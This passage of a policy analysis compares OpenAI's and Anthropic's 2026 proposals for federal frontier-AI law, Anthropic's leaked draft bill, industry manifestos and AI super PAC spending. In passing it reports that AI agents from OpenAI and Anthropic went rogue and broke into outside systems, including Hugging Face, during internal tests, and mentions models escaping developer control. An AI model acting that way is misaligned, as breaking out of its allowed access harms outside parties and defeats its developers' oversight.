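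Khan's concern about who writes the tests is more serious. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop its measures of dangerous capabilities with frontier developers, partly from data the developers supply. The government needs their expertise, but companies that help define "dangerous" can make the law easier on themselves without amending it. A new competitor would also have to meet standards that its rivals had helped write.

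OpenAI already does much of what it asked for, so the law would cost it little, and its support is weak evidence that it is sacrificing anything. But a legal duty would stop OpenAI from quietly dropping those practices when they became expensive, and it would bind competitors that had never adopted them.

Critics also thought the timing convenient. The Next Web observed that OpenAI was asking for a legal duty to report the kind of problem it had just been having, and Semafor wrote in July that the company "changed tack" after its agents went rogue. On the day of Lehane's post, Hawley opened his inquiry and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also wrote to the company. Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of taking steps to limit independent accountability and wanted answers by 24 September. He too called for compulsory independent audits, but gave OpenAI's conduct as the reason.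 The company also had commercial reasons to look responsible, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

The dates don't support the strongest version of this criticism. OpenAI proposed compulsory evaluations, yearly audits and incident reporting on 2 June, seven weeks before it disclosed the breach, so the breach cannot explain its support for federal regulation. The breach better explains what the company added afterwards, especially its proposal to extend reporting to models still in development. Lehane's explanation was that capabilities had jumped over the summer. Both explanations may be true, and the breach itself demonstrated what the models could do.

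Supporting the talks also carried little risk for OpenAI because a law was unlikely. Even in June, Semafor's reporters had found it hard to imagine a deal. On 14 September, Trump suggested that he would not sign new AI rules, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language summary of Reuters' reporting, *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026). A company can get credit for endorsing a bill that it expects to fail, without taking on any obligations. However, OpenAI put its requests in writing and in some detail, so lawmakers can hold the company to them.

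The three minimum demands in the letter from ARI and its allies offer a way to judge those requests on their content instead of their motive. OpenAI met the demand for compulsory independent audits. It did not meet the demand that states stay free to go further than Congress, because the blueprint would override their frontier safety laws. It partly met the demand that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. CAISI would write the standards for technical assessments, but the yearly audit would largely check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework.

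## Anthropic's objections and its own draft bill

Anthropic published a request for a federal law on 10 June, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. It asked Congress not to block state AI rules unless lawmakers passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Anthropic had been asking for federal rules for three months when Semafor described it as sceptical of the Senate talks.

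### What Anthropic asked for in June

Anthropic made the request in its Advanced AI Framework (2026), which proposed rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The rules would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules would address four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

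Most of the duties concerned disclosure. A developer would have to:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify every year that it had done so
- publish a report at least every six months on the risks from its models, including any substantially riskier ones it used only internally
- publish test results when it released a materially more capable model, or released a model with materially weaker safeguards
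- report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days of discovering them.

Anthropic's standard for the six-monthly reports was that a member of the public should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the developer's information. Companies could redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they would have to note what kind of material they had removed.

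An independent evaluator, with access to the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models, would then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. Anthropic worried that developers would shop around for the most lenient evaluator, so it suggested that the government rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, randomly assign highly rated ones to developers. It also wanted published standards for evaluators and raised the possibility of licensing evaluators.

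The company was much less definite about blocking models. It wrote that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, but it gave lawmakers several options instead of a single design. An agency might act if a developer had not published its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

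Anthropic listed several ways to stop the agency from abusing this power. Lawmakers could require the agency to sue for any remedy instead of imposing one itself. They could also give it what Anthropic called "cabined discretion", which would let it act only on the listed violations and never on its own view of a model's risk. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency's order might take effect at once and lapse unless a court upheld it.

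In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with Anthropic's framework, Dario Amodei sounded firmer than the framework itself. He compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. He wrote that the government should block or reverse the release of a model that fell short of high safety standards. He explained that Anthropic had earlier focused on transparency because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, but that "now the risks are clearly here". He too wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

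### The export controls of 12 June

Two days after Anthropic published its framework, the Commerce Department restricted two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). The think tank LawAI explains that the administration used its export-control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign.

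The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the government lifted them on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day.

Accounts differ on why the government acted. LawAI attributes the order to worries about what the models could do in cyberattacks. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported for Fox Business that a senior administration official blamed Anthropic for responding recklessly to concerns about vulnerabilities and losing the government's trust.

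Anthropic and the government were already in dispute. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, after which the government put the company on a national security blacklist. The June order can be read as retaliation, but this history doesn't show that it was, because the cyber risks were real. Amodei himself had written that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model posed very real risks to cybersecurity.

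LawAI called the order a "de facto licensing regime" and took it as a reason for Congress to legislate. Without a statute, officials had improvised with a power that Congress gave them for a different purpose. A company in Anthropic's position might also conclude that Congress should legislate, and that the new law should leave officials as little discretion as possible.

### The September essay and the call to Thune

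By September, Amodei wanted more than the framework contained, partly because of the Hugging Face breach. Amodei (2026) gave a second reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days after Coxon's resignation: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors.

He did not ask companies to stop training models. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and wanted outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

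1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some forms of agreement would be legally difficult without the government's help.
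3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step and asked governments to impose it on the company's rivals. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' power, since bank supervisors are backed by a regulator that can give orders, while Amodei's evaluators would observe, verify and report.

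He also addressed the objection that people have been calling for a pause since 2023. He argued that researchers would have learned little from a pause then, because models were too weak to deceive anyone competently or act in the world. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought a pause of even a year or two might greatly reduce the danger.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to him making the argument. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, a worry critics of the Senate talks had also raised that week. Amodei's request for compulsory evaluators partly addresses this worry, but his plan would still leave much of the detail to the companies.

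Amodei also spoke directly with Thune, one of the three Senate negotiators. Thune told Kight that Amodei had called him to discuss AI safety before issuing his latest public warning, presumably the September essay. They also talked about Thune's bill, but Kight did not report what Amodei thought of it.

Thune came away at least partly persuaded, though he may have been already. He told Kight that he thought the threats were real, but also complained that people were "doing a lot of fear mongering".

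### Two objections to the Senate draft

The best evidence of Anthropic's objections to the Senate draft is a two-sentence summary by Newsquawk, a financial news service, of a Punchbowl report. According to the summary, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of the risks from its systems, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power".

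Punchbowl's report most likely dates from about 22 October. The bill kept changing, so both objections probably concern its autumn version. One listing gives the report's date as 30 July, which would put the injunction power in an early version. However, the headlines around Newsquawk's item concern third-quarter company results, loans that Tesla took out in September, and earnings estimates for 23 October. News sites can refresh such headlines after publication, so they aren't conclusive. But Newsquawk also asks whether the dispute will push the bill into the next session of Congress, which is a more natural question in October than in July.

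On that dating, the objections appeared more than five weeks after Semafor called Anthropic sceptical, so they may not explain its scepticism in September. But they match what Anthropic had been publishing since June, and the company could easily have raised them earlier in private.

The disclosure objection concerned the risk reports in the Senate draft. Nobody had said that the public would see them, whereas Anthropic's framework would have made most of that information public.

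The other objection is harder to interpret. Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, would let the Commerce Department ask a court for an order suspending a model, which is an injunction, so the company cannot have opposed all injunctions. It also cannot have opposed every action against a model already on the market, because its framework allowed for that in extreme cases. The important word may be "ongoing". A standing power to intervene whenever the department judged a model too dangerous would conflict with "cabined discretion", under which officials act only on listed violations. This interpretation is a guess, because Newsquawk did not explain the phrase.

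Anthropic also seems unlikely to have held up the bill alone. In September, Thune and Cruz both described disagreements between the parties. A company's objections can delay a bill only if senators share them or want the company's support. A negotiator might also find it convenient to blame a company for a disagreement among senators.

### The bill that Politico published

On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly pitching lawmakers its own draft AI safety bill, and published the confidential text. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Politico's reporters had three anonymous sources, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft.

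The procedure for stopping a model would work roughly like this:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its frontier models. The developer may pay them, provided that the payment does not depend on the results.
2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of a listed kind tells the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
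3. The department may then petition the federal district court in Washington, DC. It has to make its own detailed case, separate from anything the evaluator found.
4. The judge decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and has to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public.
5. If the department wins, the judge can suspend the model.

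The court could act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, The News International reports.

Politico noted that the language resembles California's AI laws, including SB 53. The numbers are similar, but the draft uses them for a different purpose. In June, Anthropic had followed state law in defining a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material", and the definition helped decide which risks developers had to assess and disclose. The draft requires the risk to be imminent and makes the threshold a condition for stopping a model, which can be a high bar even if the same threshold is a low one for reporting.

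If an evaluator found that a new model would help a skilled amateur make a dangerous virus, the risk would be foreseeable and the virus could easily kill more than 50 people. But the amateur might need a year of laboratory work, and nobody would know whether such a person exists. A judge could reasonably decide that the risk was not imminent, which would let the company keep selling the model. Another judge might hold that the risk becomes imminent once anyone can use the model. The outcome would depend largely on which reading the courts adopted.

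According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier models, but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws alone. The affected laws would include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. In his June essay, Amodei had listed Anthropic's help in passing all three among the company's achievements.

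### The case against the draft

AI safety advocates, who might have been expected to support Anthropic, attacked the draft within days. The news site Transformer published the fullest criticism, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), which called the draft much weaker than the House's FRONTIER Act.

Hashim's first complaint was that the draft set no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had itself identified this danger in June. A company that picks and pays its own evaluator has little reason to pick a strict one, and the evaluator has reason to be lenient even if its fee does not depend on the result, because it will want to be hired again next year.

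He also argued that the draft made a dangerous model very hard to block. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text made him "viscerally angry". Calvin pointed out that the draft required the judge to weigh the harm of stopping a model but not the harm of leaving it in use.

That criticism fairly describes the wording but may overstate its effect. The department could win only by proving an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, so the judge would have found a grave danger before weighing the drawbacks of an order. The larger obstacle is that the department would have to prove the danger from scratch in court, to a judge who gives no extra weight to the experts who tested the model.

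A more serious charge was that the draft would leave the public less protected than existing law does. It would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and Calvin thought that it "likely makes it harder than under existing law" for a court to restrict frontier models. The events of June offer some support for a wider version of this argument, because the government used its existing powers to remove Fable 5 from public use, and under the draft it would have to persuade a judge first. It is less clear whether the draft would have prevented the June order, because the Commerce Department itself issued that order as an export control.

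Finally, Hashim objected that the law could not adapt, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden as well, only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law that overrides many state safety laws should at least create federal rules "that can evolve in time". This objection is particularly awkward for Anthropic, whose leaders believe AI is changing very quickly. Amodei had opened his June essay by complaining that Congress takes years to act, and his co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027.

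Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic first stood by the text of the bill. Its spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the proposals in the framework, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, then gave a longer reply. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and criticises that reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

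Cimino said federal policymakers had wanted to know what the framework would look like as a bill, so Anthropic had put its ideas into legislative language and shown them to a few offices. The draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because some ideas, such as those in the essay on pacing, were too new to turn into law. He also conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

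The claim that the draft merely translates the framework is only partly true, as a comparison of the two shows.

| Subject | Framework, June | Draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Published standards, with licences, ratings and pooled funding as possibilities | Registration only; developers may pay |
| Grounds for stopping a model | Missing reports, a poor evaluation or a significant risk of catastrophe | An imminent risk above the threshold for casualties or damage |
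| Who decides | A choice of designs, from an agency order to a lawsuit | One federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions |
| Updating the rules | Possible agency rulemaking, with safeguards | No Commerce Department standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| State laws | Congress overrides them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Congress overrides the frontier safety laws |

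On the power to block models, Anthropic can fairly say that it chose one of the options it had offered in June, court enforcement, though that option is the hardest on the government. The draft's changes on evaluators and state laws are harder to defend because the framework had made firm recommendations on both. Anthropic had written that Congress should not override state law without a federal regime as strong as the strongest measures it proposed. The draft would have overridden state law without meeting that condition.

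Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI, rejected the argument that the draft was only part of what Anthropic wanted. He argued that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it would accept, and that the text could become the starting point for everyone else's negotiations. He thought it was a very bad sign that Anthropic would offer such a text as late as September. If he has the timing right, Anthropic was showing lawmakers' offices its own bill during the Senate talks.

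Mowshowitz's argument about bargaining is persuasive. Legislators usually weaken a company's proposals as they look for votes, and few will demand tougher rules than the industry's most safety-minded member has asked for. Even if Cimino's account of the company's intentions is accurate, the draft could still have had this effect. In *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026), Gold described Anthropic as on the defensive after people had long seen it as the laboratory that promoted safety.

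Amodei said on 7 December that his team had written the draft bill after requests from congressional offices, that he had not read it, and that the team had gone beyond its intended task, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports. He acknowledged mistakes in the process. His account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October, which presented the bill as the company's own policy, but it makes the draft weaker evidence of what he personally wants.

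*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published a week before that, is a better guide to his own views. It outlines a federal law with five elements, including embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This proposal goes well beyond the October draft.

### Whether the objections fit together

Anthropic wanted the Senate draft to have stricter disclosure rules and a weaker power to block models. These positions are compatible because disclosure and blocking give power to different people. A published risk report helps journalists, rival researchers, state officials and customers, and no single official controls what they do with it. The power to block a model belongs to whoever runs the Commerce Department. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous and also distrusts the current administration could reasonably want much more disclosure and a tightly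 limited power to block.

Anthropic had obvious reasons for such distrust. Hashim thought the draft was clearly the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted, and he quoted Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules on everyone. Both men were inferring Anthropic's motive, while the spokesperson and Cimino presented the draft as growing out of the framework, not as a response to the export controls.

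The Commerce Department's controls cannot have inspired Anthropic's list of safeguards against overreach, because the company published the list on 10 June, two days before the department acted. The earlier blacklisting might have inspired it. The controls could explain why Anthropic offered lawmakers several options in June but only the most restrictive one by October. The draft's ban on any other official suspending a model also looks like a response to an official's suspension of one of Anthropic's models.

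Self-interest would have led Anthropic to the same two objections. The company already publishes risk reports, including a redacted one from August, so a disclosure law would add little to its burden and might add more to its rivals'. A power to block releases could do it serious harm, as it had just learned. Both motives probably mattered, but the objections cannot show which mattered more.

Distrust of the executive is a good reason for the draft to send the final decision to a court. It might also explain why the draft does not require evaluators to be licensed, since a hostile department could refuse to license any evaluator that approved of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic could have guarded against this by having an independent body set the standards, or by letting companies appeal to a judge. Distrust of the executive also does not explain why a judge should owe no deference to the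 evaluators, who would not work for the government, or why the danger has to be imminent.

Those choices are also hard to reconcile with Amodei's account of the risks. The swarm of agents he feared in September could develop inside a company between evaluations, and a lawsuit might begin too late to stop it. In June he compared AI with aviation, where a manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator before a new design carries passengers. The draft would instead let a developer release its model unless the government could prove that disaster was close.

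Anthropic can thus consistently criticize the Senate draft for requiring too little disclosure and for giving the Commerce Department too much discretion. It would have a harder time calling that draft weak overall while circulating its own. As far as anonymous accounts allow a comparison, the Senate text included a duty of care, let the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable steps at any time, and might have allowed the government to stop a model without a judge's prior approval.

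## Where other developers, investors and trade groups stood

Other companies besides OpenAI and Anthropic had a stake in the Senate draft. But Gold did not name the frontier developers that were giving Senate staff feedback on it, and Gold and Wu ranked only OpenAI and Anthropic.

Several other companies took public positions that summer and autumn on open models, the pace of AI development or federal AI rules in general. These positions are useful background, but they don't show what the companies thought of the Senate draft.

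### The July manifestos

In July, the heads of several AI companies published competing plans for very powerful AI. *AI's manifesto war*, published by Axios, described the central dispute as whether safety comes from spreading such AI or from containing it. OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone could download, modify and run, had also reached frontier-level performance.

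- On 14 July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a "Frontier AI Standards Body" to test models before release. The industry would pay for it and the federal government would oversee it. Its reviews would be voluntary at first, but might later become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems.
- On 24 July, Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that open models give American developers and cyber defenders more tools. Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI signed his letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership".
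- On 27 July, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing. He also wanted tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training a model on a better model's outputs, because both were helping China build powerful open-weight models.
- On 28 July, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments.
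- The same day, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed "Pacing the Frontier". The petition asked Washington to create international tools for slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control.

Huang and Zuckerberg mainly feared that a few gatekeepers would control AI, while Amodei and the petitioners feared that dangerous abilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them. People with these two fears would judge the Senate draft very differently, because letting the Commerce Department block a model would add a gatekeeper but may be the least that is needed to contain dangerous abilities.

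The companies' fears match their commercial interests. Nvidia sells more chips when many organisations train and run models. Meta makes most of its money from advertising and has given model weights away in the past. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free alternatives can undercut its prices. This makes each manifesto weaker evidence about where the danger lies, but it doesn't show that anyone was insincere, since people may join or build companies that fit what they already believe.

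The two camps also overlapped. Google and OpenAI signed Huang's letter even though they sell closed models. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed OpenAI on the opposing side. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the pacing petition. The letter doesn't show that Google or Microsoft would have opposed the Senate draft, because signing a general letter in favour of open models commits a company to little, and a signatory could consistently support compulsory testing.

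### Google, SpaceXAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Among the leaders of these five companies, Google's Hassabis had published the ideas closest to the draft's subject. His plan resembles the opt-in testing that Thune described, at least in its first stage. The main difference is who would do the testing. American stockbrokers already have an arrangement similar to his plan. They fund FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for them under a federal agency's supervision. Critics of the Senate talks, who worried about self-policing, would probably have the same worry about a standards body that the industry pays for. Whether they would be right depends on how much the federal overseers could overrule.

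Hassabis's support for Amodei's September essay matters because he is also chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, but it was not a corporate endorsement of any bill.

Musk's position is less clear. Berkowitz noted that Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, so his support for Amodei was a change. By 15 September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had listed him with Amodei and Altman among the leaders seeking greater government oversight. His post of 12 September does not establish that he wanted this, because "Dario is right" could refer to any of the essay's proposals, not all of which involved the government.

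Zuckerberg included governments among the powers that might control AI too tightly. This suggests he would be wary of letting officials decide which models reach the public, but it doesn't show what he thought of testing or reporting duties. Meta was also trying to influence the rules through elections. In April, *AI titans influencing regulation* (Chalfant, 2026) named Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies getting into political spending.

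The July letter is Microsoft's most relevant statement, but the best evidence of Amazon's position dates from 2025. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* compared what companies told the White House that year. Amazon complained of a "growing patchwork of approaches to AI regulation" but did not explicitly ask Congress to override state laws, and Microsoft did not raise the subject. These submissions are a poor guide to positions in 2026, because OpenAI changed its position on state laws within about a year and others may have too.

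### Nvidia's case against new laws

Huang was the most prominent executive to argue against new rules while the senators were negotiating. In his first argument, he suggested that the alarm over AI-driven cyber risk also served as a sales pitch, according to Hsiao (2026) in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*. A company that warns its model can break into almost anything is also advertising the model's abilities.

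This is probably partly true, but it doesn't explain the September alarm well. The Hugging Face breach brought OpenAI a Senate investigation and hostile letters, which few companies would choose as marketing. Huang had a commercial interest too, because a slowdown in AI development could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

*Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026), published on 16 September, reported Huang's second argument, that market forces could manage the risks without new laws. A day later, *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his remarks at a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles, where he said lawmakers should regulate products rather than regulate AI like social media.

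The best version of this argument starts with the many uses one model can have. A model can kill pedestrians if it steers a car, or miss a tumour if it reads X-rays. Agencies that oversee cars and medical devices already understand those dangers and can set a standard for each. A general regulator of models would have to judge a system before anyone knew how people would use it. It might forbid a harmless system, or approve one that later proved dangerous in a use it had not considered.

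This works well for ordinary harms but badly for the ones the senators had in mind. No product regulator is responsible for a general chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, so there was no product to regulate. Market forces don't help much either, because most of the people an engineered virus would harm are not the developer's customers, and the damage could exceed what the developer could pay.

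Huang later addressed internal tests, arguing that laboratories unable to contain their experiments should close (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut*, 25 September 2026). This goes further than the Senate draft, which would at most have blocked particular models. However, a laboratory that is making money may not close voluntarily. If Huang meant that the government should close it, officials would need the legal power to do so and evidence that the laboratory had lost control, which testing and reporting duties could provide.

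Ingham reported that Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, objected, like Nvidia, as Anthropic called on laboratories to set joint safety standards. Companies outside the leading group have reason to share Khan's concern about who writes the tests.

### Smaller firms, open models and China

The other arguments against new duties concerned who would pay for them and who would gain. In June, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, criticized a bipartisan House bill in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. He said its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing duties could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records at risk. The bill, probably an early version of the FRONTIER Act, would have fined a frontier developer $1 million for each violation, an amount that is trivial for Google but could be serious for a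 startup.

The Senate draft would have covered only the most capable models, so most small companies would have had no direct duties under it. The concern about burdening small companies would grow over time if Congress set the threshold at a fixed level of capability rather than by rank among developers, because cheaper computing would let smaller companies cross it every year. Exempting them would be hard to justify, since a model that can help make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a small company builds it. Lawmakers could reduce the cost to these companies by paying for the tests or providing them through CAISI, though that would give the government more to do.

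The draft might also have affected small companies that build on other developers' models. If the government blocked a release, they would lose a tool they had planned around. Anthropic's customers had experienced this in June, when the company withdrew Fable 5.

Open models raise a harder problem because a company that has published a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, add a filter or withdraw the model, as it could with a closed one. Copies remain on other people's computers, and users can strip out safeguards. The Senate draft's duty of care could therefore have restricted open models without mentioning them. If "reasonable steps" included monitoring a model after release, no developer could publish frontier weights and comply. A court order would also do little once thousands of people had copies, so officials would have to act before release.

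Supporters of open models think such restrictions would mean losing a lot. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Researchers can inspect and change an open model in ways that a closed model's owner doesn't allow. Companies can use open models to avoid depending on one supplier, and defenders can adapt them to protect their own systems.

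These are strong reasons to exempt weaker open models, which the draft would have done by focusing on the most advanced ones, but they are less convincing for a model that provides serious help with mass killing. The case for openness is better for cyber risks than for biological ones because defenders can often patch software within days of finding a flaw, whereas making a vaccine against a new pathogen and giving it to the public takes much longer.

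Opponents of regulation also pointed to China. In 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* promoted limits on state AI laws partly as a way to beat China in the AI race, by encouraging investment and sparing small businesses from inconsistent rules. Cruz chaired the committee then too, so one of the three negotiators already supported the argument. The objection, as stated, was to 50 sets of rules, so a single federal law could address it.

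The stronger version of the argument is that if American companies delay their models while Chinese developers publish comparable ones, American users can download the Chinese models, and the danger arrives anyway with less American influence over it. Kimi K3 made this more plausible, but the argument's force depends on how long the law would delay releases. A few weeks of testing would probably not change which country leads, while a year's pause might. Amodei's answer was to slow Chinese developers as well, through the controls on chips and distillation. Nvidia would lose sales under tighter chip controls, which gives Huang another reason to reject that answer.

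### Trade groups and Andreessen Horowitz

It is hard to infer a company's position from its trade group's statements because members disagree. In 2025, for example, TechNet asked the federal government to seek a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until there were national standards. TechNet's members included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, according to Obsolete, but in its own submission Anthropic did not ask the government to override state laws.

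Common Dreams reported that two other business groups, the US Chamber of Commerce and the "Information Technology Council" (probably the Information Technology Industry Council, or ITI), had backed Cruz's earlier SANDBOX Act. Cruz's office promoted the bill as a way for developers to test and launch AI without "outdated or inflexible federal rules". J.B. Branch of Public Citizen objected that it would make public safety optional. A group could support the SANDBOX Act, which concerns everyday regulation, and still accept a narrow law on catastrophic risks.

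Caleb Max, who heads the National Artificial Intelligence Association, hoped for federal legislation but thought it was becoming less likely by the day. He told Semafor in June that a bill could pass if Congress produced a framework and Trump put some weight behind it, which he called "our biggest hope". A person familiar with the industry's thinking told Semafor that companies were growing impatient because states were moving first. That helps explain why businesses that disliked regulation might still want Congress to act.

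Andreessen Horowitz, a technology venture capital firm, wanted Congress to act for a similar reason. In 2025 it asked for a federal law that "preempts state-specific restrictions on model development". Such a law could impose few duties of its own, but the Senate draft combined a narrower override of state law with new duties. The 2025 request therefore doesn't show whether the firm supported the draft. Its election spending gives a better idea of its priorities.

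### The campaign money

Two networks of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates) took opposing sides of the industry's dispute in the midterms. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules, while Public First wanted stronger safeguards. Each had one arm to support Democrats and another to support Republicans.

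Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) used federal filings to identify them as the network's largest backers. By April, the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

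OpenAI supported the talks and asked for compulsory audits, while its president, Brockman, was funding campaigns against heavy regulation. The donations came from the Brockmans personally, so they don't establish the company's policy, but a senator could reasonably wonder why he made them.

On the other side, Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs, by July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic had barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because money for other work lets a group spend more of its remaining funds on campaigns. Amodei also personally gave $1 million to the Public First network.

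Estimates of the total differ depending on whether they cover donations or campaign spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Sataua put the super PACs' spending on House and Senate races at $79 million, across 68 seats.

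The two networks fought hardest over the House seat for New York's 12th District, in New York City, where Democrats held their primary in June. Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

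By late June, groups that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, while groups that favoured faster development had spent $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Adam Kovacevich, founder of the trade group Chamber of Progress, told the magazine it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

Both networks had good records in the primaries. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office counted 25 winners among Leading the Future's 28 candidates, with two contests still to come. Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, the one in which it backed Bores. These figures are less impressive than they look because a group can back candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found this pattern at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that was a model for the AI groups. Fairshake won all 74 races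 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

After New York, the AI groups became much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres. The table lists five of the candidates the groups supported in closely watched November races, using Sataua's figures.

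| Race | Candidate | Network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
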